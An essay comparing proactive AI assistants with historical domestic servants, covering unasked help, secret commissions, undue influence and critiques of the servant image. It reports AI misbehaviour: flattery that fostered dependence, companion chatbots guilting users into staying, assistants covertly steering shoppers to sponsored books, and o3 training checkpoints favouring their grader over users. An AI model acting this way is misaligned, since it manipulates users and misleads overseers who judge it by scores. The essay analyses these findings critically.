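Help may lower a person in others' eyes even when it doesn't hurt their own confidence. In *The New Social Image* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026), 50 people watched four videos of a team meeting in which the team lead had a mock AI assistant called TAI. The videos varied in whether TAI was competent and whether it spoke only when the lead addressed it or kept speaking up unasked. Half the viewers answered questions as if they were the lead, and half as if they were members of the team.

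The competent TAI did well when it waited to be asked. When it volunteered help, people imagining themselves as the lead saw it as much more like a superior, rating it 5.20 out of 7, up from 2.28. Team members' ratings rose from 2.52 to 4.48. Team members also thought the lead had less autonomy, rating it 2.40 out of 5, down from 3.59.

The lead's reputation was better when TAI was incompetent. When it volunteered bad ideas, the lead had to correct it, and team members rated his sense of responsibility at 6.00 out of 7, compared with 4.16 when it volunteered good ones. Viewers in the lead's place felt more positive about the situation when TAI was competent, while those in the team members' place felt less positive. One team member remarked that the lead didn't seem to have many ideas of his own. A user could therefore leave a meeting pleased with the support and unaware that it had hurt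 their reputation.

But the most damaging video was hardly a fair test of initiative. TAI finishes the lead's sentences, and he replies, "I was just about to say the same thing!", much as the footman John corrected the cribbage score in front of company. If TAI had sent the lead the same ideas an hour before the meeting, it would still have been proactive, and he could have presented them himself. The colleagues were also strangers watching a short scene, with 25 people for each point of view, while real colleagues have months of other evidence about who has ideas.

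### When people welcome it

Plenty of people like unasked help, including many of the hotel guests and bored social media users. Even in Harari and Amir's experiments, people were still fairly willing to accept it. Ghosh and colleagues cite older research, including a comparison of three robot characters (a buddy, a butler and a sidekick) in which people preferred the more proactive ones. In another study they cite, people preferred a service robot that guessed what they needed and checked with them over one that suggested or took actions based on strong assumptions.

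Some people even resent being asked. In 1999 Sherman's Luxury Garden put cards in the bathrooms asking guests to hang up their towels if they didn't need clean ones every day, and it received many complaints. A manager summed them up as "I pay top dollar; I shouldn't have to worry about this."

People seem to resent unasked help much more when they take pride in the task. A guest does not think less of herself because someone else changed the towels, or because someone brought her an umbrella, since the rain is not her fault. But people do take pride in giving a presentation or bathing a child. Harari and Amir chose the presentation because it displays a person's competence. They expect help with routine or private tasks to be less threatening, although they did not test any such tasks.

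A present is also easier to enjoy if the recipient is free to ignore it. The guest who did not want a chocolate chip cookie left it on the plate, and nobody expected a thank-you note. But even in a luxury hotel, when a guest named Shirley complained that her upgraded room smelled musty, the staff acted as if she wasn't grateful enough for the upgrade. She had wanted fresh air, and was briefly in the same position as the bride with the tablecloth.

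How the helper learned of a need also matters. Tom had told the hotel about his low-fat diet, so the plain strawberries showed that someone had listened, whereas Proust had told Martha nothing about her own diet. An audience can also spoil help that would be welcome in private, as it did for the lead in the video.

Even within one inbox, a task can meet some of these conditions and not others. A user might be glad to have an assistant watch her internet bill but offended if it drafted her toast for her sister's wedding, even though the toast is harder and she may be further behind on it. Harari and Amir propose letting users set how much initiative an assistant takes for each kind of task. They haven't tested this, and few people will think to set a rule for wedding toasts until an assistant has already drafted one for them.

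## Tips, commissions and influence over the employer

Employers also had to ask whose interests a servant's help served. A butler who recommended a wine merchant might know his master's taste very well, or he might be getting a share of the bill. Guests tipped other people's servants and tradesmen paid them commissions, and the servants tended to favour whoever was paying.

### What guests paid

Vails were tips that guests gave to a household's servants. *The history of tipping* (Azar, 2003) traces them to sixteenth-century England, where visitors gave them for work beyond the servants' usual duties. By 1760 servants expected them from everyone who came to dinner or stayed the night.

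A Victorian article in Dickens Journals Online collects stories about vails, the tips that servants expected from departing guests. One man pays a shilling each to get back his coat, hat, stick and umbrella, then tells the servants to keep his gloves because they aren't worth a shilling. This may be a story about Jonas Hanway, who campaigned against vails and was famous for carrying an umbrella when few London men did. The Duke of Newcastle's cook returns a crown to Sir Timothy Waldo, saying that he does not take silver. Waldo pockets it and replies that he does not give gold. Lord Poor, an Irish peer with a small pension, agrees to dine with the Duke of Ormond only if the duke gives him a guinea each time to cover the vails. People had been retelling these stories for decades and had probably embellished them.

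Vails ought to have made servants attentive to guests, and at first they may have. Azar has a simple model of tipping that helps explain why this wore off. Let s be the quality of the service, t(s) the tip it earns and e(s) the effort it takes. The servant chooses s to make t(s) − e(s) as large as possible, so he improves the service until a little more would take as much effort as it earned:

t′(s) = e′(s)

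If every guest pays the footman the customary shilling however well he serves them, better service earns him nothing extra, so he does best by making as little effort as he can.

Some servants also tied tips to service by punishing or threatening guests who gave too little, so guests tipped partly to protect themselves. Such a guest might find his horse injured, or hear a footman mutter about spilling a plate of gravy on his breeches next time.

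The host suffered too. He paid servants to make his friends comfortable, but some friends stopped coming because of the expense of vails. Vails also let him pay lower wages, however, and Azar mentions a master who took a share of them and gave large parties to increase his income.

In *Eight letters to His Grace* (1760), Hanway proposed higher wages in place of vails (tips from guests). The same year, a meeting of nobility and gentry in Edinburgh voted unanimously to abolish vails and raise servants' pay. The Duke of Norfolk and several other English employers raised wages by what they thought the vails were worth. The employers had to guess generously for this to be fair, because only the servants knew how much they had been collecting.

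An attempt to end vails in London in 1764 caused a disturbance, though accounts differ. Azar writes that servants broke lamps and windows and that several people were hurt. The Richmond Fed says they threw rocks through the windows of the meeting hall. According to the Victorian article, the trouble was at Ranelagh, a pleasure garden, where people hissed at masters who had forbidden vails. The servants had a reasonable grievance, since many had presumably accepted their wages expecting tips from guests as well.

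The campaigners only partly succeeded. According to Azar, a guest on a week's hunting visit in the early twentieth century could still expect to hand out about $100 in tips.

### What tradesmen paid

Tradesmen's commissions to servants were usually secret, whereas a host could see his servants lining up in the hall for tips. In an 1879 guidebook excerpted in Victorian London's *Professions and Trades*, Charles Dickens, the novelist's son, called these commissions an "almost universal London custom, and a fruitful source of deliberate waste". The cook usually received a shilling in the pound, or 5 per cent, according to Edwardian Promenade's *The Duties of the Cook and the Parlourmaid*.

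Suppose a cook earned £30 a year, which is within the range Dickens gives, and the family spent £200 with the tradesmen who paid her commission. She would have received £10 from them, equal to a third of her wages. To earn another pound, she had to get the family to spend another £20. Giving her the pound would have cost the family much less, and Dickens advised employers to pay well and forbid perquisites.

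A cook who earned commission on her orders still anticipated what the family wanted, and ordered butter before it ran out, but she ordered more than they needed. Her account book would look honest because the family had received everything on the bill.

Commissions could also corrupt a servant's advice. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Russell of Killowen, told the House of Lords in April 1899 about a landowner who discovered that his gamekeepers were taking money from his gunsmith. The landowner presumably relied on these men to judge his guns. When he protested, the gunsmith replied that he could not supply him without paying the keepers, because they would then report that the guns were unsatisfactory and find fault with the ammunition.

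Some employers preferred not to know. In the June debate, also in Hansard, the Bishop of Winchester read out an answer from a vet whom coachmen pressed for bribes. The vet thought such employers "would rather be robbed than bothered". When he told one about the demands, the employer said that it was unfortunate, that nothing could be done, and that it was a pity the vet had raised the matter.

Russell objected to commissions because they created a conflict between a servant's interest and his duty, and said "the vice of this thing is its secrecy". He did not want to ban them altogether. A coachman who told his master about the coachbuilder's commission, and got his consent, would have nothing to fear. Under Russell's bill, courts would have treated a secret payment as corrupt unless the defendant proved it was harmless.

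Parliament passed a milder law, the *Prevention of Corruption Act 1906*, six years after Russell's death. It covered anyone who worked for somebody else, so it applied to butlers as well as clerks. A servant who corruptly took a gift for favouring a tradesman could go to prison for up to two years, and so could the tradesman. But prosecutors had to prove the corruption, and in England they needed the consent of the Attorney-General or Solicitor-General.

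The Spectator (1909) printed a campaigning league's list of 13 convictions under the Act. Only one case involved a cook, and the butcher was fined £2 for sending her meat. A tailor's salesman was fined £5 for offering a hotel porter threepence a name for a list of guests. The editor had heard of many tradesmen who now refused to pay cooks and butlers, which suggests that the Act worked more through fear of prosecution than through convictions.

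The Spectator (1909) pointed out that gifts made with the employer's knowledge remained legal. In The Spectator's *Tradesmen, Servants, and Secret Commissions* (1910), the league offered employers forms on which servants would promise to take nothing from tradesmen without written permission. A 1921 press report in the National Library of New Zealand describes servants still taking commissions and householders still paying for them, many without knowing it.

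Employers could also sue without having to prove a corrupt motive. The judge in *Industries General Mortgage Co Ltd v Lewis* (judy.legal) explains that a payment is a bribe in civil law if the payer knows he is paying the other side's agent and doesn't tell the other side. The Prevention of Corruption Act 1906 stayed in force until 2011, when the Bribery Act 2010 replaced it.

### Managing the employer

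A servant could also gain influence over an employer without a tradesman's commission, often through good service. An old man's companion who opens his post spares him from dealing with the bills, but she can also hold back a nephew's letter until after Christmas. When the nephew calls, she can report that he asked after his uncle's health or that he asked what the house was worth. If only she knows where the medicine is and how the old man likes his eggs, he will hesitate to quarrel with her. After a few years, he may not know whether she is running the household for him or controlling his decisions.

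The best-known servant who manages his employer is P. G. Wodehouse's fictional valet Jeeves. In *Jeeves Takes Charge* (1916), the idle young Bertie Wooster is engaged to Lady Florence Craye, who orders him to steal his uncle's scandalous memoirs before they reach the publisher. Bertie takes the parcel and hides it, but Jeeves, his new valet, quietly posts it to the publisher, and Florence breaks off the engagement. Bertie sacks Jeeves, who then explains that he used to work for Florence's father and that Bertie would have been unhappy with her. By morning Bertie agrees, and as a peace offering he tells Jeeves to give away a checked suit that Jeeves dislikes, but Jeeves has already given it to the under-gardener.

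This is a clear model of steering someone for their own good because Wodehouse makes Jeeves right. A real employer can't be sure that his valet is. Jeeves still overreached, since he could have told Bertie what he knew about Florence and let him decide. In his defence, Bertie would probably have ignored him, but a valet with worse judgment, or one who feared losing his job when his master married, could make the same defence.

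### Abdul Karim and the Queen

To judge Abdul Karim's influence over Queen Victoria, we have to rely on witnesses who mostly wanted him gone. Karim came from Agra in 1887, aged 24, to wait at her table for £60 a year. Smithsonian magazine's *Victoria and Abdul* recounts that he cooked her a chicken curry and began teaching her Urdu. Within two months she was writing to him directly instead of sending instructions through her staff. She soon made him her Munshi, or clerk and teacher, and relieved him of menial work.

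He had plenty of opportunity to influence her. The Victorian Web's review of Shrabani Basu's biography of the pair describes him helping with her letters and official boxes, and keeping her company as her Scottish servant John Brown had done until his death. Victoria never visited India and learned about ordinary life there from Karim, who chose what to mention, even if everything he told her was true. Karim, a Muslim, told her about conflicts between Hindus and Muslims, including disturbances during the festival of Muharram (Salaam). He asked her several times to support the Muslim side.

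Karim also asked for favours, such as a pension for his father and a promotion for his former boss. Queen Victoria gave him land in Agra, a series of honours and the use of three houses. Alistair Lexden describes him as charmless, and reports that some of his fellow servants from India complained to Victoria before they went home that he was "a very bad man".

The courtiers' letters about Karim are vicious. One lady-in-waiting wondered why the plague had not killed him. Arthur Bigge, a private secretary, wished him and his father a happy and lasting retreat in jail. Members of the Household talked of a "black brigade" in the palace and threatened to strike if the Queen took Karim on her next trip to Europe, according to Dawn's *The Munshi and the Queen*. When he visited India, the viceroy's men followed him looking for incriminating evidence and found none. Victoria told her staff that they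 were jealous and that their complaints were "race prejudice".

She was largely right. The courtiers had resented Brown too, so some of the hostility was ordinary jealousy of a favourite. But they objected to eating at the same table as Karim because he was Indian, and they would have kept objecting however well he behaved. We should therefore discount much of what they wrote about his character.

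They also had their own influence to protect. Private secretaries had a large say in what reached the Queen, and Karim gave her a way around them. Every viceroy who wrote to her gave her a partial view of India, and Karim may have done the same. She also had plenty of independent advice, since her staff constantly told her what they thought of him. The surviving evidence fits a man who used his unusually good access to ask openly for favours from an employer who enjoyed granting them, but it falls well short of showing that he controlled her.

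The evidence is incomplete because people who disliked Karim destroyed some of it. After Victoria died in 1901, her son Edward VII had guards seize her letters to Karim and burn them. Basu also used Karim's diary, which his nephew's family had kept, but the diary has its own bias.

### Gifts to carers

If a relative had asked a court to cancel a gift like one of Victoria's, the court would have had to decide whether Karim had obtained it through undue influence, which means abusing a position of trust. English judges allow a good deal of persuasion. In Hall v Hall (1868), Sir James Wilde told a jury that someone making a will "may be led but not driven". A companion may be kind to an old man in the hope of a legacy, and may even remind him that she has no pension, as long as the decision is still his.

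English courts sometimes presume that a gift made during the giver's lifetime resulted from undue influence. The person challenging the gift must show that the giver placed trust in the recipient and that the gift is too large for ordinary motives to explain. The recipient must then prove that the giver acted freely, which is easiest if the giver had independent advice. In Re Craig (1970), a widower in his eighties had given his secretary-companion most of his fortune of about £40,000 in under six years. The judge cancelled the gifts because the widower had come to depend on her and she could not show that he had decided independently.

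Such presumptions put the burden of proof on the recipient, who was there, because a family can seldom prove what happened. The giver may be dead or confused, and a carer who controlled the visits may be the only other witness. It took a butler's secret recordings to expose what people were getting from Liliane Bettencourt.

Under section 21380 of the California Probate Code, a court must presume fraud or undue influence when a dependent adult makes a gift to a carer, whether by will, trust or other means, in a document signed while the carer was working for them or within 90 days before or after. The carer can keep the gift only by proving with clear and convincing evidence that there was neither. A carer who fails to prove this must pay the costs of the case, including lawyers' fees. Small gifts and gifts to close relatives are exempt, as are gifts that an independent lawyer has discussed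 with the giver and certified.

Such rules can also defeat sincere gifts. In Bernard v. Foley (2006), California's supreme court applied an earlier version of the state's rule to two old friends of Carmel Bosco, who had looked after her in their home at the end of her life. Three days before she died, she changed her trust to leave them most of her estate. The court ruled that friends could count as carers, so the two lost the gift. The legislature later exempted many unpaid carers who had known the person beforehand. A paid carer who becomes a friend gets no such exemption, although she may have done more for her employer than the relatives who inherit instead.

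As a made-up example, suppose that 20 of 100 large gifts to carers result from pressure and 80 are sincere. If relatives have to prove the pressure, they might succeed in 5 cases. If the law presumes pressure and carers have to disprove it, courts might cancel 18 of the 20 pressured gifts, which is 13 more. But they might also cancel 16 of the 80 sincere ones, because those carers have no witnesses.

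The rule may be better than it looks, because the two mistakes are not equally serious. A person who gives in to pressure may lose the money they need for their own care, while a sincere giver can protect the gift by seeing a lawyer. If half of the sincere givers did so, the rule would defeat 8 of their gifts instead of 16. People who decide in the last week of their lives, as Bosco did, are the least likely to see a lawyer.

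### Teaching people what to want

Sherman found that luxury hotels created guests' needs as well as meeting them. Some guests, especially those who had grown up with less money, arrived unsure what they were allowed to request. Staff kept supplying things before they asked, which taught them what they could request, and several became more demanding. One guest, Andrew, turned down two rooms at a German hotel before accepting a suite with a canopy bed, and concluded that sometimes you have to "get a little pushy".

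Kim, who stayed in luxury hotels for work but was not wealthy, told Sherman that "a luxury once tried becomes a necessity." One Christmas she refused to stay at a Holiday Inn, and her sister asked what on earth was wrong with it.

Sherman did some of this herself at the concierge desk. A woman she calls Mrs MacKenzie was planning New Year's Eve and could not decide between a limousine and a sedan. Sherman told her that New Year's Eve came only once a year and that she should have what she wanted. "You should be in sales," said Mrs MacKenzie, and chose the limousine. Sherman rang back to warn her about a ten-hour minimum, which brought the cost to about $900. Mrs MacKenzie said she had been thinking about Sherman's remark and would keep the limousine.

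In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. By that definition, Sherman did not manipulate Mrs MacKenzie. Sherman told her the price and did not care which car she chose, and Mrs MacKenzie noticed the effect of the remark and joked about it. If the limousine company had been paying Sherman a 5 per cent commission, the same friendly remark would have had a hidden purpose, and Mrs MacKenzie would have had good reason to feel cheated.

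The hotel is harder to judge because it did profit when guests learned to want more. But guests knew they were in an expensive hotel with staff whose job was to please them, and Sherman notes that workers could not impose needs on anyone, so I would call most of the hotel's influence marketing. Still, people can fail to notice influence even when nobody hides it. Kim saw how much she had changed only when someone repeated her Holiday Inn remark to her weeks later.

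A satisfaction survey would not detect this change, because Kim probably enjoyed every luxury stay and felt the loss when she had to go without. Another guest, Dorothy, thought she would feel bad going back to the kind of midrange hotel she used to stay at in Venice. A more useful test, from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, is whether a person would endorse their reliance if they reflected on it. When Kim reflected on hers, she laughed and asked, "What's the matter with me?"

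### What a provider gains

A provider can earn money from an assistant's suggestions, much as a cook did from the butcher. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy things inside ChatGPT. It said merchants would pay a fee on each sale, but that the fee would not influence which products ChatGPT showed. If several merchants sold the same product, however, ChatGPT would consider whether each one offered Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. OpenAI published all this, so the fee was not secret in Russell's sense, though a shopper would have had to read the small print to know about it.

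Advertising gives a third party a more direct interest. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States. It promised to label them and keep them from influencing answers. The same month, Anthropic said that Claude would not have ads. Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose which ads to show them since December 2025. A subscription removes the advertiser, but the provider still wants the subscriber to renew.

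In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi and colleagues had people choose a book from a large catalogue, using either an ordinary search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. The search engine gave sponsored books better placement, and 22.4% of the people using it chose one, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. With an assistant that promoted sponsored books in conversation, 61.2% chose one, and most people did not notice the steering.

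Labelling the books as sponsored did not significantly reduce the effect, which casts doubt on Russell's view that openness cures the problem. The master of Russell's coachman had time to consider the commission and could refuse it, whereas these shoppers were given a label in the middle of a persuasive conversation. Asking users to approve purchases would not help much either, since the shoppers had chosen the book themselves. The stakes were low, though, and people might resist more when choosing a mortgage.

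Outsiders can also tamper with what an assistant reads so that it favours their product, as *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed with simulated users.

Providers can also gain when users come back. In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks, but did look at whether people returned each day, week or month, as a sign that the product was useful. Return visits are some evidence of usefulness. But Kim also kept going back to luxury hotels, and a provider can't tell from a return visit whether the person is better off or merely unable to do without the service.

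Flattery can bring users back. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it agreed with users too readily. The company said it had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again, so a provider that relied on their ratings would have concluded that it should flatter them more.

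Some products do more to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that when users said goodbye to companion chatbots, more than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hinting that the user would miss something. In experiments, such replies led to up to 14 times as much further conversation, and people stayed because they were curious or angry, not because they enjoyed it. Companion apps sell companionship, so this is weak evidence about an assistant that monitors the internet bill.

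Dependence is harder to attribute to the software. In a four-week trial with 981 people, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so people who were already lonely may have used it more.

An assistant may also end up serving whatever scored it in training, even if what earned a high score isn't what anyone at the company wants. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training adjusts the model to score higher. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers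 wanted another, then tested which it favoured. Versions from later in training favoured the grader more.

That run had no safety training, so the result doesn't show how often a finished assistant does this. But a provider can't assume that a model with good scores has learned to care about the user, any more than Russell's landowner could trust his keepers' praise of the guns. If a grader rewards an assistant whenever the user accepts its suggestion and keeps the service, the assistant might become very good at finding subscriptions the user has stopped using, yet never mention when its own goes unused.

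## How far the comparison with servants holds

An employer's praise could be as misleading as a high score in training. In the 1930s, the employers of Margaret Powell, a London cook, ordered a savoury made from the kipper left over at breakfast. Powell had already thrown it into the pig bucket, so she fished it out, rinsed off the tea leaves, dropped it in the washing-up water and hid the taste with bottled sauce. Her mistress sent the parlourmaid down to say that it was the most delicious savoury the family had ever eaten.

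We know about the bucket because Powell wrote a memoir. If the mistress had left the only account of that dinner, Powell would be known as a cook who could do wonders with leftovers. Louvier retells the story in *‘Not fit to eat in the same room as other human beings’*, a study of 54 servants' autobiographies.

### The bias of the record

Davidoff (1974) warns in *Mastered for Life* that most of the written evidence about domestic service comes from employers, and from the more powerful and articulate among them. Davidoff went looking for servants' accounts, but still worked from 200 autobiographies by employers and 75 by servants. Official enquiries were not much better. In 1916 the Women's Industrial Council passed over servants' meals, remarking that there were not many complaints.

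In their autobiographies, servants describe chairs without backs and kitchens that smelled of drains. One cook thought it unfair that the family ate a hot supper while the staff had bread and cheese, so she cooked extra for the staff. When the employers found out and objected, she carried on, and the servants ate beside an open drawer where they could hide their plates.

These accounts have their own bias. Louvier points out that people misremember, and that jokes about maids tricking snobbish employers were already popular when these women were in service. Powell may have embellished the kipper story as she retold it.

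It is even harder to know what servants thought while they were being polite. Employers praised humility, meekness and good temper, but Davidoff observes that the relationship between master and servant often produced slyness and an "uncanny" ability to see through the master's weaknesses. She writes that "we do not know" whether deference was a mask or whether servants had come to believe in their own unworthiness.

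Historians have since found former servants who remembered the work fondly. But part-time cleaning still replaced live-in service after the Second World War, and Todd argues that nobody has explained how both can be true. Part of the answer may be that some women liked their mistresses but still preferred a job that left their evenings free.

A footman who brought the mustard quickly may have been devoted, frightened or hoping for a tip. This uncertainty about motive matters less for some of the earlier lessons than for others. Beeton and Swift are unreliable on how servants behaved, but they knew first-hand what annoyed employers, so we can trust them on where help became overreach, at least among people rich enough to keep a footman. The court cases about credit are also good evidence, because each had an opponent with money at stake and a reason to dispute the other side's story. The workers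 themselves made the complaints about unwanted gifts.

The evidence on how well servants guessed is much weaker. Beeton's valet, who knows exactly how warm his master likes the dressing room, is an ideal, and no household kept a count of wrong guesses. Diaries can't supply that count because people write down what surprises them. Suppose a maid does 1,000 things unasked in a year and gets 20 of them wrong. If her mistress writes down half of the mistakes and one in a hundred of the successes, her diary will contain about ten of each. A historian reading it could conclude that the maid was wrong half the time, when her actual error rate was 2 per cent.

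The manuals' advice to be unobtrusive also needs careful reading, because it mixed consideration with rank. The hotel waiter who tapped softly on Herbert's door was letting a child sleep. But Price mentions households where staff had to turn their faces to the wall when an employer passed, which marked their rank without helping anyone rest. Price also mentions etiquette books that told servants not to "breathe heavily" in the room.

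### Five differences that affect overreach

Servants got tired, which limited how much unasked help they gave. A maid who had to carry tea up four flights of stairs would want to be fairly sure that somebody wanted it. Whether or not AI models have interests, an AI assistant does not get tired, and a fifth suggestion takes it hardly any more effort than the first. The provider pays for the computing, which limits how much help the assistant gives but does not make that help more welcome. An assistant is therefore more likely than a servant to overreach in small ways.

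But servants' needs could also tempt them to take from their employers. In the 1820s the writer Hannah More was old and confined to an upstairs room, and the sister who had managed the servants had died. According to Davidoff, the staff had such a good time at More's expense that she overspent her income by £300 in a year. Her friends eventually moved her into lodgings and dismissed the servants. An assistant has no use for an employer's wine, so this kind of abuse is less likely, though its provider may have interests of its own, as the cook's butcher did.

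Servants who felt ill-used could resist by leaving "without reason", or by staying and sulking, mishearing orders and spoiling things. One cook said she answered bells slowly to make up for what she wasn't getting. After a doctor accused his two overworked and underfed maids of stealing the kidney gravy from breakfast, one of them urinated in the gravy pan, saying she would see that he had plenty.

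An assistant is much less likely than a servant to do harm out of resentment. But when resentful servants were slow to answer bells, an attentive employer could tell that something was wrong in the house. A maid whose mistress kept ignoring her suggestions would probably stop making them out of hurt or boredom. An assistant takes no offence, so it can go on offering the same unwanted help for years unless its designers make it stop.

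**The number of people served.** In 1838 an English judge said that a man could not be the servant of several people at the same time, and that someone who worked for several was "rather in the character of an agent". Technology companies also use the word "agent" for software that works for millions of people.

Suppose an assistant with ten million users has a habit that suits 95 per cent of them, such as mentioning family birthdays at breakfast. The habit will look like a success in the provider's figures, but each year's birthdays will bring unwelcome reminders to 500,000 people, including some whose families no longer speak to them. A footman who made this mistake would have upset one household, and the butler would have told him to stop. Because each household had its own servants, their mistakes also varied from one household to another.

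A provider can learn from early complaints and correct an assistant's habit for every user, while each new footman had to learn about creaking shoes for himself. So scale probably makes overreach less likely in common situations and more likely in unusual ones. Personalisation should reduce this difference, but only for users who give the assistant some sign that they are unusual.

Servants forgot things, and when they left, they took much of what they knew with them. This annoyed hotel guests, who asked what had happened to everyone who knew them. But someone who had given up drinking or ended an engagement could be relieved to have a new maid who didn't know about their past.

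An AI assistant with ten years of mail can keep all of it, which makes overreach more likely. It has more old facts that may no longer be true, and more true ones that the user would rather not hear about. *Alexa, Tell Me about Your Mother* (Lingel and Crawford, 2020) lists "selectively deleting things that should be forgotten" among the skills of the idealised secretary. Few AI assistants do much of this. They can also forget the wrong thing, as Summer Yue's agent apparently did when it lost the instruction to wait but still had the inbox.

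Good records do prevent some mistakes. A servant who forgot that a guest couldn't eat nuts was more dangerous than one who remembered too much.

**The provider.** A mistress hired her cook, gave her orders and could dismiss her. A user can do something similar with an assistant, but the provider trains it, can change its behaviour overnight and decides what it may never do. This control makes the worst overreach less likely. A dot should refuse to transfer money however sure it is that the user would be pleased, and few butlers had a rule that firm or a second system to enforce it. Petty overreach is harder to predict, because a provider may want its product to speak up slightly too often so that people notice it, or to keep quiet so that subscribers don't leave.

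These differences suggest that assistants will steal less than servants did but interrupt more. They also mean that rules of thumb from domestic service need adjusting for software. Fatigue, embarrassment and forgetting helped hold back a helpful footman, so designers have to replace them with other limits.

### What perfect anticipation cost Mrs Wilson

In Robert Altman's film *Gosford Park* (2001), Mrs Wilson is a murderer and the housekeeper of an English country house in 1932. She tells a young lady's maid that good servants have "the gift of anticipation". She says she knows when the family will be hungry or tired "before they know it themselves", so the food is ready and the bed is turned down.

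In the film *Gosford Park*, the housekeeper Mrs Wilson says, "I'm the perfect servant. I have no life." Years earlier, she worked in a factory owned by her current employer, Sir William McCordle. He made her pregnant, and she gave up the baby. When her grown son arrives as a visitor's valet, she realises that he has come to kill Sir William. She poisons Sir William first so that her son won't hang for it, and never tells her son who she is.

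Real servants worked hours like those in the film. Louvier gives the timetable of Lavinia Swainbank, a housemaid at a stately home in Windermere in 1922. She finished her first round of work before breakfast at eight. She had to make beds, lay fires, clean bedrooms and bathrooms and change her uniform before lunch at one, and do the silver, the water cans and the lamps before tea at four. In 1938 the Minister of Labour said that the question with industrial workers was always how many hours they should work, whereas with domestic servants it was "how much time they should have off".

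Mrs Wilson also knows Sir William far better than he knows her. She can predict to the minute when he will be hungry, while he has no idea that his housekeeper has a reason to want him dead. Davidoff thinks this ignorance was built into such relationships, because it was "the essence of mastery" that subordinates' lives did not matter to the people they served. Boyle found that some of today's butlers accept the work willingly, for the money, the craft or the company of the rich. But even a willing butler has to spend much of the day noticing other people's tiredness before they do.

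Carrigan, in *Artificial intelligence as the perfect servant*, wonders whether digital assistants might make this standard of anticipatory service ordinary. After many years of shopping with Ocado, an online grocer, Carrigan was mildly frustrated that it had never identified its customer as a vegetarian. A Victorian employer would have had to pay a servant for a year to expect that kind of attention. If software can anticipate people's needs without anyone spending their life in service, that sounds like a clear improvement. Critics of the servant model reply that it still burdens people whom the user can't see.

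### The case against the servant model

Phan (2019), in *Amazon Echo and the Aesthetics of Whiteness*, studied commercials, customer reviews and press reviews of the Echo, the speaker that houses Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Other scholars had compared such assistants to housewives. Phan argues that Amazon sold Alexa as an idealised domestic servant who sounds like an educated, native-speaking white woman, although many of the servants in the American homes this image evokes were not white.

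Lingel and Crawford quote a journalist's account of the life story that Amazon's designers invented for the character. She comes from Colorado, has a degree in art history and enjoys kayaking. She has no employer to fear and no children waiting at home, so customers can enjoy the idea of having a servant without thinking about what service was like for the women who did it.

Owens writes in *Hey Google, Talk Like Issa* that by the 1920s, Black women were a "permanent pool of servants" across the United States, partly because white women were leaving for jobs that excluded them. Employers expected them to be always available and never to speak out of turn, and designers want much the same from voice assistants. Owens also cites a study of speech recognition systems from five large companies, which made about 35 errors per 100 words with Black speakers and 19 with white speakers. So some Black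 users got worse service as well as an uncomfortable reminder of this history. The systems tested are several years old, and newer ones may do better.

The second charge is that the model hides labour. In *Voice assistants*, an extract from their 2020 book *The Smart Wife*, Kennedy and Strengers argue that Alexa's soothing voice keeps users from thinking about mines, toxic waste and insecure outsourced jobs. *The Inattention Economy* (Nakamura, 2026) describes Kenyan women who earned two dollars an hour reading and labelling violent, racist and sexist text to make ChatGPT safer to use. Some workers were haunted by what they had read. Their employer, Sama, ended its work for OpenAI eight months early. Nakamura adds that some digital labour is merely boring and may even be fun. But exposing the people who do it, Nakamura argues, spoils the magic of systems that "seem to know what you want before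 you want it".

Phan's third point may be the most serious for proactive assistants. A servant takes orders, so a person who thinks of Alexa as a servant will think that they are in charge. Phan argues that this gets the power relationship backwards and makes surveillance harder to confront. Kennedy and Strengers similarly compare Alexa to the Borg in *Star Trek*, whose drones all belong to one collective mind. A user who gives Alexa an order is also dealing with a company that hears millions of such orders.

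These critics can sometimes draw on the historian Markus Krajewski, but his argument is different. His book *The Server* traces the computer server back to the servant, according to Enfilade's *New Book* (2018), so he treats the comparison as part of the history of computing. In *Ask Jeeves*, his example is a search engine named after Wodehouse's valet. Servants carried messages, collected news and sometimes spied. During the nineteenth century, telegraphs and telephones took over much of this work, and employers' speech to servants shrank to short commands. Krajewski thinks the change from servant to search bot was small by then. If he is right, the search engine could still act as an informer, as servants had, after the company dropped the butler from its branding.

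These criticisms are strongest when applied to the use of the servant image in advertising. Phan's evidence covers how Amazon presented the Echo and how reviewers talked about it, but doesn't show whether owning one makes anybody treat people worse. OpenAI's fuzzy coloured dots have avoided most of the racial coding, but they hide the workers just as well, and perhaps better, because people don't look at a dot and think of paid workers.

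A good reply is that a history of service doesn't have to recommend it, just as engineers can study a collapsed bridge without endorsing its design. Much of the record is about failure: the footman who read the petition, the keepers who took the gunsmith's money, the employers who gave away tablecloths, the mistress who praised the kipper. Hannah More's household shows what can happen when the person served can no longer check on the servants. These cases are useful because the relationship was unequal and private and depended on trust that people often abused, and a friendlier comparison would provide fewer of them.

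This reply works only if it includes the servants' side. A designer who read Beeton but not Harriet Jacobs would learn how to please a mistress without learning what people suffered in having to please one, and all of Phan's criticism would apply to that designer.

It also doesn't answer the charge about hidden labour. But the household is a better comparison here than the critics allow, if we compare the assistant to the whole staff rather than to a single servant. Davidoff describes how upper servants kept clean by passing the dirtiest work to lower ones, whose existence the great households denied as far as they could. Guests who admired the butler's white gloves never met the girl who scrubbed the pans. The women in Kenya who read vile text to keep a chatbot polite were in roughly her position.

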